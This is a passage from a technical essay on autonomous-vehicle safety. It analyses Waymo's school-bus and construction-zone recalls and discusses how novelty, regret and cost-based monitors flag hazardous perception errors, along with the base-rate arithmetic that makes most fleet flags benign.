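The features for making way existed before August, but the behaviour appeared only with the new release. School buses presumably looked the same in September as in July, so a novelty score calculated from the images and a fixed training set would not have changed when the cars began to pass them.

Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that waiting for a school bus took priority over making way. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. A year later NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, and that NHTSA has yet to determine what caused those later ones. For now, they show that the cars failed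 in a recognisable situation, but don't establish that a perception error was the cause.

One of the later incidents involved a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

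The question suggests the software was uncertain about the bus or its signals, although a car might also send one as a routine precaution. Either way, the request for help would have been a better reason to review this recording than the street's appearance. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

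Waymo's account of its first recall over freeway construction zones is less specific. The account, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of events.

The first group of incidents happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, when six cars "did not recognize" signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. This wording comes closest to describing a perception error, but it could mean either that the detector missed the sign or that the software detected a sign but didn't work out that the ramp was closed.

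The second group of incidents happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where seven cars entered closed lanes by driving between cones. Waymo says this happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation concerns a decision and the second perception or interpretation. The filing leaves open which applied, and again gives no separate cause. The remedy addressed both possibilities and also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

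These failures came in clusters, with five cars on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Because the fleet's cars run the same software, whatever confuses one car at a closure is likely to confuse the next. A weakness can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then cause several failures in a day.

In November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles and followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to Claims Journal, Waymo attributed the recall to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, and was still working on a remedy. Waymo reported no resulting collisions or injuries. Neither account identifies whether the source was perception, prediction or decision,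 so this case also shows a failure in a recognisable situation but doesn't establish a perception error.

### Are such scenes really in-distribution?

Scenes that are familiar to a human driver, such as a closed lane or a stopped school bus, may not be common in the software's training data. Orange cones may be common in the data, for example, while a gap between cones that looks like an open lane is rare. Waymo's filings don't describe the training data, so they don't show how many closures of each kind it included.

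Whether a scene counts as new also depends on how detailed its description is. Any city training set surely includes a pedestrian near parked cars, but it may have no exact match once the description adds the pedestrian's pose, the colour of the coat, the angle of the sun and the gap between the cars. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion possible combinations, and a training set of 10 million scenes can contain at most 1% of them. At that level of detail, almost every scene is new, including the ones the car handles perfectly.

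These mechanisms differ in whether the scenes are in-distribution. Ambiguous or wrongly labelled scenes can be in-distribution by any reasonable standard, since the training set may contain many of them. Traffic lights on a truck are out-of-distribution if the description of the scene includes their being on the truck. Weak subgroups and shortcuts fall in between, because the training set often contains examples of them, but too few to outweigh the rest of the data.

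### Does every error reveal a hidden novelty?

A defender of novelty scores could object that errors on familiar-looking scenes only show the limits of current scores. They would argue that if the model got a scene wrong, the scene must have differed from the training data in some way that matters, and a better score would have measured that difference. The objection has some merit. Engineers who find that a detector misses kneeling pedestrians may well discover that the training set contained hardly any. The cars with open bonnets in *VISLIX* looked like a similar problem.

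But novelty doesn't explain every error. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks got some of its own training images wrong, which are as familiar as an input can be. Novelty also doesn't explain errors on ambiguous readings, where the same input can have different correct answers at different times. The school-bus failures that Waymo described began with a change in the software rather than in the buses.

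A weaker version of the objection is that some description always separates the errors from the successes. This is true for any set of distinct recordings, because an engineer can list the scenes where errors occurred and define "novel" as "on the list". That score has an AUROC of 1 on past recordings, but it can't help find new errors because it is defined only after the errors are known.

An explanation found afterwards becomes useful if it also holds for scenes other than the ones that suggested it. One of the *VISLIX* experts noticed snow in some images and wanted to know whether it harmed the detector. An engineer can test this by writing down the attribute, collecting new recordings with and without snow, and comparing the error rates. If the detector does worse in snow on the new recordings too, the fleet can search for snow from then on.

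The fresh recordings matter because a search through many subgroups always turns up some that look bad. Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of missing any object, whatever its attributes, and an engineer examines 10,000 subgroups of 20 objects each. About 430 of them will show a miss rate of 25% or more by chance alone. Each would look like a hidden weakness, and the engineer could probably think of a reason for most of them.

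## When does a perception error become a hazard?

Many perception errors never affect how the car drives, and many of those that do put nobody at risk. For hazards that arise through perception errors, the share of flagged scenes that are hazardous is therefore a product of two probabilities. Let F mean that a score flagged the scene, E that perception was wrong in it, and H that the error made the vehicle's behaviour hazardous. H can't happen without E, so

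P(H | F) = P(E | F) × P(H | E, F)

Suppose, hypothetically, that perception is wrong in 10% of flagged scenes and that 5% of those errors are hazardous. Then 10% × 5% = 0.5% of flagged scenes are hazardous. Even if every flagged scene contained a perception error, only 5% would be hazardous, assuming the same share of errors were hazardous.

The second factor depends on whether the scene was flagged as well as on the error, because errors in flagged scenes may be more or less dangerous than errors elsewhere. The formula also leaves out hazards that arise when perception is correct. If the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses detected the buses correctly, the formula needs a separate term for those cases.

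### Distance, speed and time

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary object R metres ahead and takes τ seconds to react. To stop in time, it must brake at

a = v² / (2(R − vτ))

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a more general version of this formula to grade detection errors. They count less than 2 m/s² as safe and more than 6 m/s² as imminent danger, and take 10 m/s² as the limit of emergency braking. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an object that should have been detected at 30 metres, the formula gives the following:

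| Speed | Detected at once | Missed for 1 second | Missed for 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 1.9 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 7.1 m/s² |
| 54 km/h | 4.4 m/s² | 10.7 m/s² | collision |

Failing to detect an object for one second is a mild inconvenience at 36 km/h but leads to a crash at 54 km/h, unless the car can steer around the object.

Sideways position matters just as much. If a detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there and the phantom is in the car's lane, the car brakes for no reason, which is dangerous with a motorcycle close behind. If the phantom is on the pavement and appears to be standing still, many planners would carry on or slow down slightly. Kaul and colleagues show that a metric can get this wrong. One phantom in their data was about 32 metres to the side, well off the road, yet it got a high score for unnecessary braking, even though their measure of the steering needed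 to avoid it was zero.

The score for a phantom is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. A phantom that lasted 12 seconds and called for gentle braking at 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted 1.5 seconds and called for 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. This is a reasonable measure of disruption but a questionable measure of hazard, since a motorcyclist behind the car probably has the most trouble with sudden hard braking.

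Kaul and colleagues ran three detectors on two driving datasets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their criticality thresholds. The share above the thresholds depends heavily on how they decide whether a collision is possible. On nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, the detectors together missed a car or truck 12,656 times. When the test allowed for any moderate acceleration or steering by either vehicle, 2,946 of these misses (23%) required braking of at least 4 m/s². When it used one predicted path for each vehicle, only 47 did (0.4%). The broad test includes many cars on the far side of the road, and the narrow one can exclude a car that is about to turn. The true second factor for these misses could lie between the two percentages or outside them, because some cars counted as missed were detected slightly more than 2 metres from their labelled position.

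### How many frames does a dangerous miss take?

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analyzed a scenario in which a car with a lidar detector that runs ten times a second approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A tracker keeps each object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Using physics and simulation, they found that braking must be interrupted for at least 0.48 seconds, or five frames, to cause a collision. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames.

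On test data, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. If misses in different frames are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses during an approach of up to 55 frames is at most about 1 in 90,000 in uncrowded scenes. The bound for crowded scenes is about 1 in 500, partly because only 67 test frames were available, which made the error rate uncertain.

However, Salay and colleagues point out that independence is a poor assumption for unusual cars. A detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it, and the tracker can't follow a car the detector never found. Novelty can therefore raise the second factor as well as the first, because errors on unfamiliar objects may last longer. This is a good reason to flag novel objects, though the case study didn't measure how much longer those errors last.

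They also place the errors in a longer chain. The probability of a crash caused by a particular pattern of errors is

P(crash | scenario, errors) × P(errors | scenario) × P(scenario)

The last term is how often the car encounters situations where the errors could matter. A detector that misses stopped cars is more dangerous in a city with a junction every 500 metres than on an empty country road, even if it misses the same share of stopped cars in both places.

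### Would the planner have acted differently?

An error can occur close to the car and last several seconds without affecting the plan. If a detector misses a pedestrian waiting at a red light, and the car is stopping for the light anyway, the plan stays the same. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that a model's competence on an input depends on how the system uses the output.

Whether a perception error becomes a hazard also depends on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners in simulation on the same objects, counting a drive as successful if it had no at-fault collision, off-road driving, rule violation or stall. With correct objects from the labels, one planner succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in 56.8%. Improving the detections helped the better planner with all three detectors tested, but helped the weaker one with only two. An operator who replaces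 the planner therefore has to estimate the second factor again, even if the perception system stays the same.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a mathematical model that separates perception failures from driving-policy failures. A perception failure makes a policy failure more likely, but an accident still requires the policy to fail in the same situation. In the model, such double failures were much rarer than cases where the car detected the hazard correctly and then handled it badly. That result depends on the assumed failure rates, which don't come from a real fleet.

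### An alarm based on cost

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents an alarm for prediction errors that matter to the planner. Trajectory prediction is the step after perception, in which software forecasts where other road users will go. Suppose the software predicts that a car in the next lane will stay there. If the car instead moves into the automated vehicle's lane, the situation is worse than planned and the alarm should go off. If it turns away, the prediction is just as wrong, but the alarm should not go off because the situation is better than planned.

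It works like this:

1. The predictor samples M possible futures for each nearby road user.
2. The planner calculates a cost for each future, with a higher cost for, say, a shorter time to collision. The costs are sorted as ĉ₁ ≤ … ≤ ĉ_M.
3. A moment later, the software calculates the realised cost c* from what the road user has actually done.
4. The alarm goes off if c* ≥ ĉ_(M−n), where n sets how far into the upper tail the realised cost must fall.

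With M = 20 and n = 0, for example, the alarm goes off only if the outcome is at least as bad as the worst of the 20 predictions. A dangerous event doesn't set it off if any of the predictions was worse.

Farid and colleagues tested the alarm on 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving. They labelled 3.5% of these by hand as containing a harmful prediction error, without looking at the costs. The alarm had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a detector that reacts whenever a road user does something the predictor rated unlikely. At its best threshold, the alarm missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and gave a false alarm on 8.4% of the other stretches. Harmful errors were so rare that most of its alarms would still be false.

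They also used the cost-based alarm to search logs of human driving without collisions. The likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the stretches of driving, while two versions of the cost-based alarm flagged 5.4% and 6.4%, a far more manageable number to review. In one scene the alarm flagged, a pedestrian at a crossing was predicted to stand still but moved quickly towards the car. Because the logs had no collisions or labels, they couldn't measure how many important scenes the alarm missed.

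### Regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, compare what the car did with the best thing it could have done. Let â be the plan the car carried out, h what the other road users actually did, and R(a, h) the planner's reward for plan a in those circumstances. The regret is

Reg = max_a R(a, h) − R(â, h)

If the prediction was wrong but the car's plan was still the best available, the regret is zero.

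Rewards are hard to compare between situations. In one of their examples, the car predicted that a stopped truck would move, changed lanes and collided. In another, it swerved sharply to avoid traffic at a junction. The regrets were 11.4 and 11.7, which puts the collision slightly below the swerve. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities,

P(a | h) = exp R(a, h) / Σ_b exp R(b, h)

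where b runs over all the candidate plans, and define generalised regret as

Reg = max_a P(a | h) − P(â | h)

This compares each plan with the alternatives available in the same situation. The collision now scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

They simulated 96 scenarios of 20 seconds each and added up the regret from each time the car replanned. They then picked the 20 worst scenarios by regret and the 20 worst by displacement error, the average distance between predicted and actual paths. The lists shared only 7 scenarios (35%). Two random lists of 20 would share about 4, so the size of a prediction error was a poor guide to whether it mattered. In one scenario with a large displacement error but low regret, the software kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes.

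Farid's detector flagged all 96 scenarios. Nakamura and colleagues suspect this is because the predictor was trained on real recordings, while the simulated drivers behaved differently. The predicted costs were then so far from the realised ones that every scenario looked like a failure. The detector was designed to ignore harmless surprises, but in effect it was detecting the change from real roads to simulation. Regret avoids this problem because it doesn't use the predicted costs.

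To find out whether high-regret scenes are useful for training, they set aside 20 scenarios for testing and fine-tuned the predictor on some or all of the other 76. Only three of the test scenarios had high regret. The table gives the collision cost on those three, averaged over three training runs for each fine-tuned version.

| Scenarios used for fine-tuning | Collision cost | Change |
|---|---|---|
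| None | 10.8 | |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 | −31% |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 | −33% |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 | −65% |
| All 76 | 1.2 | −89% |

Choosing by regret reduced the cost about twice as much as choosing at random. But there were only three test scenarios, so one unusual scene could account for much of the difference.

### From prediction to perception

The idea also applies to perception, but the data needed are harder to get. A prediction error becomes clear within seconds, when the other car turns or doesn't, but a missed pedestrian may never appear in the log. Farid's alarm calculates the realised cost from the car's own perception, so if the detector misses the pedestrian, the cost stays low and the alarm doesn't go off. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that detection and tracking failures could corrupt the regret.

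An operator therefore needs an independent record of what was there, from a person or a stronger system such as Motional's cloud labeller. If o* is the true set of objects, ô the detected set, and π(ô) the plan the car makes from what it detected, a version of regret for perception would be

Reg = max_a R(a, o*) − R(π(ô), o*)

A missed pedestrian adds nothing to the measured hazard if they don't affect the best plan, and neither does a phantom object on the pavement that the planner ignores. The accuracy of this measure depends on the reward. If the reward has no term for vehicles behind, braking for a phantom object will appear to do little harm even when a motorcycle is following closely.

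Researchers had already developed similar metrics for object detectors. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared two of them. The planning KL-divergence (PKL), which dates from 2020, runs a planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones. Each run gives a probability distribution over the car's future positions, and PKL measures how much the two distributions differ. A score of 0 means the errors made no difference to the plan. The Object Criticality Model weights each object by its distance, whether it is on a collision course and how soon it would collide. It then calculates precision and recall with those weights, without running a planner.

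On 894 nuScenes samples, the rank correlation between the two metrics was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.6 when Rønnestad and colleagues deleted correctly detected cars near the vehicle and kept only scenes with at most four cars. In one scene, a right turn at a junction, the metrics ranked two detectors in opposite order. PKL gave the better score to the detector that had reported two phantom cars almost directly in front of the vehicle. Deleting the nearest car from the other detector's output even improved its PKL score slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31.

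PKL measures a change in the plan, but that change can be harmless or even make the car more cautious. The criticality weights can rate an error as serious even when it doesn't change the plan. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both. That seems sensible for ranking errors, but neither score is a probability of hazard that an operator could put into the two-factor formula.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses a metric that separates safe from unsafe misdetections by the direction of the error. The metric covers only unobstructed objects that matter for planning. A detection counts as unsafe if it places an object's nearest surface too far away by more than a set margin. For example, a one-metre error may make the vehicle stop too late if it places a car too far away, but may make it stop early if it places the car too near.

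### End-to-end systems

Some newer systems use one large network to plan a path from sensor data. They may still produce a list of objects, but the plan may not depend on it, so an error in the list may have no effect. Researchers have therefore started to predict bad plans directly.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether novelty scores could identify failed plans from VAD, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes recordings. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if it collided with someone whom the human's path avoided. Novelty scores on VAD's image features and bird's-eye-view features had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. A small network given only the car's motion, its driving command and the planned path reached 0.90.

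In the same study, a bird's-eye-view novelty score predicted errors in another network's lane map with an AUROC of 0.73. The two networks perform different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result fits the idea that novelty tracks perception errors better than it tracks their consequences.

The AUROC of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because the definition of failure depends partly on the planned path, which the monitor can see. When Advani and colleagues asked instead whether the plan would pass within a metre of another road user, the AUROC fell to 0.70. A plan that is 2 metres from the human's path may also just be a little slower. Since the car in the recording never followed VAD's plan, the test can't show whether VAD would have corrected the plan half a second later.

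*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor called RiskMonitor in simulation, with the car acting on its warnings. RiskMonitor learns from past plans to predict which plans will lead to collisions. Its stronger version also uses the planner's predictions of where other road users will be relative to the planned path. On nuScenes recordings, at a threshold that caught half of all collisions, 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct, depending on the planner. When the simulated car braked to a standstill on each alarm, the collision rate of a planner called UniAD fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

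That is a large improvement, but the simulator creates dangerous situations on purpose, and about half of its samples were collisions. Collisions are extremely rare in ordinary traffic, so the same monitor might stop the car needlessly there far more often than it prevented a crash. The monitor may be more useful for choosing recordings to review, where a needless alarm wastes only a reviewer's time, than for controlling the brakes.

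### Errors that are harmless only today

All of these methods judge an error by the scene in which it happened, but the same error might be dangerous in another scene. If a detector misses a kneeling pedestrian on the pavement, the regret is zero, but a later miss of the same kind in the road could be fatal. An operator who discards every harmless error may therefore discard the only early evidence of a dangerous fault.

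Nakamura's results give this objection some support. Fine-tuning on all 76 scenarios reduced collision costs more than fine-tuning on the 20 with the highest regret, and even the 20 with the lowest regret helped in dangerous scenes. But part of that improvement may have come from the predictor adapting to simulated drivers, which training on any of the scenarios could cause. The experiment can't separate this effect from the correction of hidden weaknesses.

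To judge a weakness rather than a single error, an operator would have to average over the scenes in which it could appear:

P(hazard from the weakness) = Σ_s P(s) × P(E | s) × P(H | E, s)

Here s is a type of scene and E is an error caused by the weakness. The recording contains one example of s, in which P(H | E, s) happened to be low. To use invented figures, suppose the detector misses 40% of kneeling pedestrians wherever they are. Suppose also that 95% of kneeling pedestrians are on the pavement, where a miss is harmless, and 5% are in the road, where half of the misses are hazardous. The hazard rate is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1% of encounters with kneeling pedestrians, although 97.5% of the recorded misses are harmless.

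Other errors are harmless for reasons that don't depend on luck. A detector may miss parked cars at 100 metres on a slow street but find them all by 60 metres, with plenty of room to stop. One way to tell these errors from the one involving the kneeling pedestrian is to repeat the miss in simulation, with the object moved into the car's path or the car driving faster. If the plan stays safe in every realistic variation, the operator has good reason to set the error aside. If moving the pedestrian two metres leads to a collision and the detector is likely to make the same error again, the error deserves attention even though the original scene was harmless.

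## What share of fleet flags prove benign?

If hazards are rare, most flags will be benign even when the detector is very good. Here a flag is benign if the vehicle's behaviour in the scene was not hazardous, whether or not perception was correct. The benign share depends on how rare hazards are, what fraction of them the detector flags, and how often it flags harmless scenes. Calculating it doesn't require the error rate among flags or the hazard rate among errors, the two factors from the previous section.

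### The base-rate calculation

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Out of N clips, πN are hazardous, and the detector flags rπN of them. It also flags f(1 − π)N harmless clips. Precision, the share of flags that are hazardous, is therefore

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

and the benign share is one minus this.

Suppose a fleet records 1,000,000 clips, of which 100 are hazardous. A detector flags 95% of the hazardous clips and 5% of the rest.

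| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |

Of the 50,090 flags, 99.81% are benign and 95 mark hazards, a precision of 0.19%. The detector is still useful because hazards are about 19 times as common in flagged clips (one in about 527) as in random clips (one in 10,000).

The same formula written as odds shows where the 19 comes from:

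precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is hazardous by r / f, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Better recall can't help much, since flagging all 100 hazards would raise precision only to 0.20%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.1%, with recall unchanged, the detector would flag about 1,095 clips and precision would be 8.7%. For half the flagged clips to be hazardous, it could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless clips.

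### What fewer false alarms cost

An operator needs a better score to cut false alarms by a factor of 50 while keeping recall at 95%. Only raising the threshold on the same score will usually discard hazards too, because some hazardous clips score lower than some harmless ones.

In a simple model, the scores of harmless clips follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and those of hazardous clips follow one with mean d, both with unit variance. At threshold t, the detector flags a share f = 1 − Φ(t) of harmless clips and a share r = Φ(d − t) of hazardous ones, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With d = 3.29, the detector can match the example's r = 95% and f = 5%, and its AUROC is 0.99. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to d = 0.95.

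| AUROC | False-positive rate | Hazards found, of 100 | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 95 | 50,090 | 0.19% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 58 | 1,058 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 24 | 50,019 | 0.05% |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 2 | 1,002 | 0.16% |

At the stricter threshold, the excellent score misses 37 hazards that it had found at the looser one, and the mediocre score misses nearly all of those it had found. An AUROC of 0.99 is also very optimistic. Henriksson and colleagues tested a score for perception errors on unfamiliar street datasets and measured AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.79.

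### How rare are hazards on real roads?

The figure of 100 hazards in a million clips was invented. A real figure, often quoted, is "less than 0.03%", from a public dataset of unusual driving scenes collected by Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study in which Waymo started with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. Software using hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

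The 0.03% figure is the share of miles that fit a list of "long-tail" situations. The list includes cyclists losing control and debris in the car's path, but also freeway merges, groups of cyclists and detours around roadworks. A car may handle all of these properly, and it can behave hazardously in an ordinary scene that isn't on the list, so the base rate of hazards could be lower or higher than 0.03%. The figure is also closer to a minimum than a maximum for long-tail miles, because the reviewers looked only at what the software had selected.

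The number's meaning can also change when others repeat it. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, write that safety-critical interactions account for less than 0.03% of driving time. If they took this figure from the Waymo dataset, as seems likely, they turned a share of miles into a share of time and relabelled long-tail situations as safety-critical. The change of unit alone could matter, because if a car passes roadworks at a third of its usual speed, they take up about three times as large a share of its driving time as of its miles.

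*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) counted rare objects and scenes instead. It combined 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets, and people searched every image for 90 classes, such as deer, wheelchairs, fire engines and open car doors. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images (less than 0.073%), and some appear in fewer than 50.

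Each of the 90 classes is rare, but together they account for 513,265 labelled objects in the training and validation images, about three for every two images. A detector that correctly flagged all of them might flag a large part of the collection. Many of those flags would be harmless, since the classes include traffic cones, hydrants and statues of cows. Embacher and colleagues chose classes partly for their effect on driving, but an image counts if it shows the object, regardless of what the car did. They also chose the datasets partly for diversity, so the shares may differ from those in a fleet's recordings.

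Much recorded driving offers little opportunity for harm. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the recording car never moves in 20.44% of the clips in Waymo's motion dataset. In 30.39% of the clips, no other road user is within 10 metres at the start.

How well a detector's published precision applies to a fleet also depends on the base rate. Embacher and colleagues note that corner-case datasets often contain their rare classes about ten times as frequently as unfiltered driving does. A detector with 50% precision at a base rate of 0.5% would have about 9% precision at a base rate of 0.05%.

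### False alarms in simulation

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) reported an early test of a novelty score against crashes. Their tool, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as its novelty score. They trained three steering networks and the autoencoder on sunny drives around three simulated tracks, then added darkness, rain, snow or fog. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm during a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

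They set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution F to the reconstruction errors from normal driving. For a target false-alarm rate ε, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

so that a share ε of the fitted distribution lies above it. The table gives the combined results for a variational autoencoder, one of their two best versions on these measures.

| Target rate | False alarms, sunny | False alarms, altered conditions | Failures caught | Alarms that were right |
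|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% | 28% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% | 32% |

(The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results show that it belongs to the 5% setting.)

The stricter setting lost 111 of 405 correct alarms and raised precision by only four percentage points. At both settings, the false-alarm rate in altered conditions was well above the target because the score rose in rain or darkness even when the car stayed on the road. A fleet operator who sets a threshold on summer recordings can expect a similar excess of false alarms in a dark, rainy November.

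Precision was about 30% partly because the simulated cars failed often. At the 1% setting, 4.3% of the windows preceded a failure. If only 0.01% did and recall stayed the same, precision would be about 0.1% at the false-alarm rate for altered conditions and about 3% at the rate for sunny ones.

Other versions of the tool caught almost no failures at the 1% setting, and one autoencoder missed all 526. In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) had the same problem with similar monitors in the same simulator. At the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, true and false alarms both fell to zero or nearly zero, so they used 5%. This may be partly because a fitted curve is least reliable in its tail. SelfOracle's actual false-alarm rate on sunny drives was 0.2% when the target was 1%, so the threshold was stricter than intended.

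Monitors that measure the driving network's own uncertainty have since done better. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used disagreement within an ensemble of steering networks as the score. They compared this with MC-Dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, with SelfOracle, and with ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that influence the network. The test contained 265 failures. The last column is a rough conversion to a base rate of 0.01%, assuming 5% of the windows in the test preceded a failure.

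| Monitor | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 4% |
| 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 0.7% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 0.3% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 0.1% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 0.06% |

Even for the best monitor, which was right 96% of the time in the test, about 96% of flags would then be benign. The conversion is only illustrative, because the 5% is assumed and because Grewal and colleagues describe the false alarms as coming from normal drives in one place and from altered conditions in another. In the 2019 study, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate at the 1% setting differed more than twentyfold between the two.

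SelfOracle's precision was 60% here and 32% in the original study, although both used the same simulator. The collection of failures and the way of counting alarms were different, so precision depends on the test as well as the monitor.

Some of the failures occurred in ordinary sunshine, because Grewal and colleagues had deliberately included badly trained steering networks. SelfOracle caught 57% of these failures, while the five-network ensemble caught 92%. This fits the earlier evidence that a score based on the model's own outputs can detect errors in familiar scenes that a score based on images misses.

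### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

In the simulator, researchers could use the failures to find the threshold that would have worked, but an operator looking for unknown hazards has to choose one beforehand. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference choosing beforehand makes. They tested 24 monitors for classifiers of small images on nine threats, such as unseen classes, blur and adversarial changes. The monitors had to reject the classifiers' wrong answers and accept the right ones.

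Dang and colleagues got the best results when they chose thresholds using examples of the same threat that appeared in the test. Results were worse when they had only examples of other threats, and adding those examples to ordinary images was no better overall than using ordinary images alone. They suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores too widely to show where the threshold should go. Published results therefore probably overstate how well a threshold would work in a fleet if it was tuned on the same kind of novelty as the test.

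Papers often avoid the choice by setting the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The resulting 5% false-positive rate produces 49,995 benign flags in the example of a million clips.

For cases without examples of the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend maximising the geometric mean of recall and specificity, √(r(1 − f)). This balances missed errors against false alarms as rates, so the rarity of errors does not affect the choice of threshold. For the normal distributions above with an AUROC of 0.99, the chosen threshold gives 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and 99.81% of the flags are again benign. This method may be reasonable for a classifier that is often wrong. For a fleet, it makes more sense to start from the number of flags that reviewers have time for, and then estimate how many of them will be hazards.

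### Mislabelled benchmarks

Some apparent mistakes by novelty detectors come from errors in the test data. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, examined a widely used set of 1,852 images that should contain no object from the detector's known classes. They found 220 such objects across 104 of the images. These made up about 13% of the detections by a detector trained on everyday photographs, and about 14% of those by one trained on BDD100K street images.

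If a detector finds a car in one of these faulty images and the novelty filter correctly classifies it as familiar, the benchmark still counts it as a missed novelty. Removing the images reduced the measured share of missed novelties by 9.9 percentage points for the everyday detector and 5.6 for the street detector.

The opposite mistake, labeling unfamiliar objects as familiar, inflates the number of false alarms. Wu and colleagues used another detector to check street images that were supposed to be familiar, and estimated that 16.5% contained at least one object of an unknown class. Those objects made up about 4% of all the objects found, so the benchmark would record a 4% false-positive rate even for a perfect novelty detector. Correcting the labels wouldn't make the flagged objects hazards, because an unfamiliar object beside the road can be benign.

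Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting results with unusual examples of known classes removed, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. This improved the results of every filter they tested. Removing these examples helps show why a filter performs poorly, but they are the kind of object that causes benign flags on a street, such as a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The results with those examples left in are therefore more relevant for estimating a fleet's benign share.

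### Evidence from recordings

When Waymo searched its logs of real driving, reviewers rejected 70% of the miles that the software had selected, or about 4,800 miles. The false-positive rate was only 0.075%, since the fleet had driven almost 6.4 million miles. Most of the selected miles were still false positives because the situations the software was searching for were so rare.

Neither the 70% of selected miles that reviewers rejected nor the 30% they confirmed measures how many novelty flags are benign. The software selected miles by searching for listed situations, whereas a novelty score flags whatever is unlike the training data. Reviewers also judged whether a scene was long-tail, not whether the car behaved hazardously in it. If, to use invented figures, one in ten of the confirmed miles and none of the rejected miles involved hazardous behaviour, 97% of the selected miles would be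 free of it.

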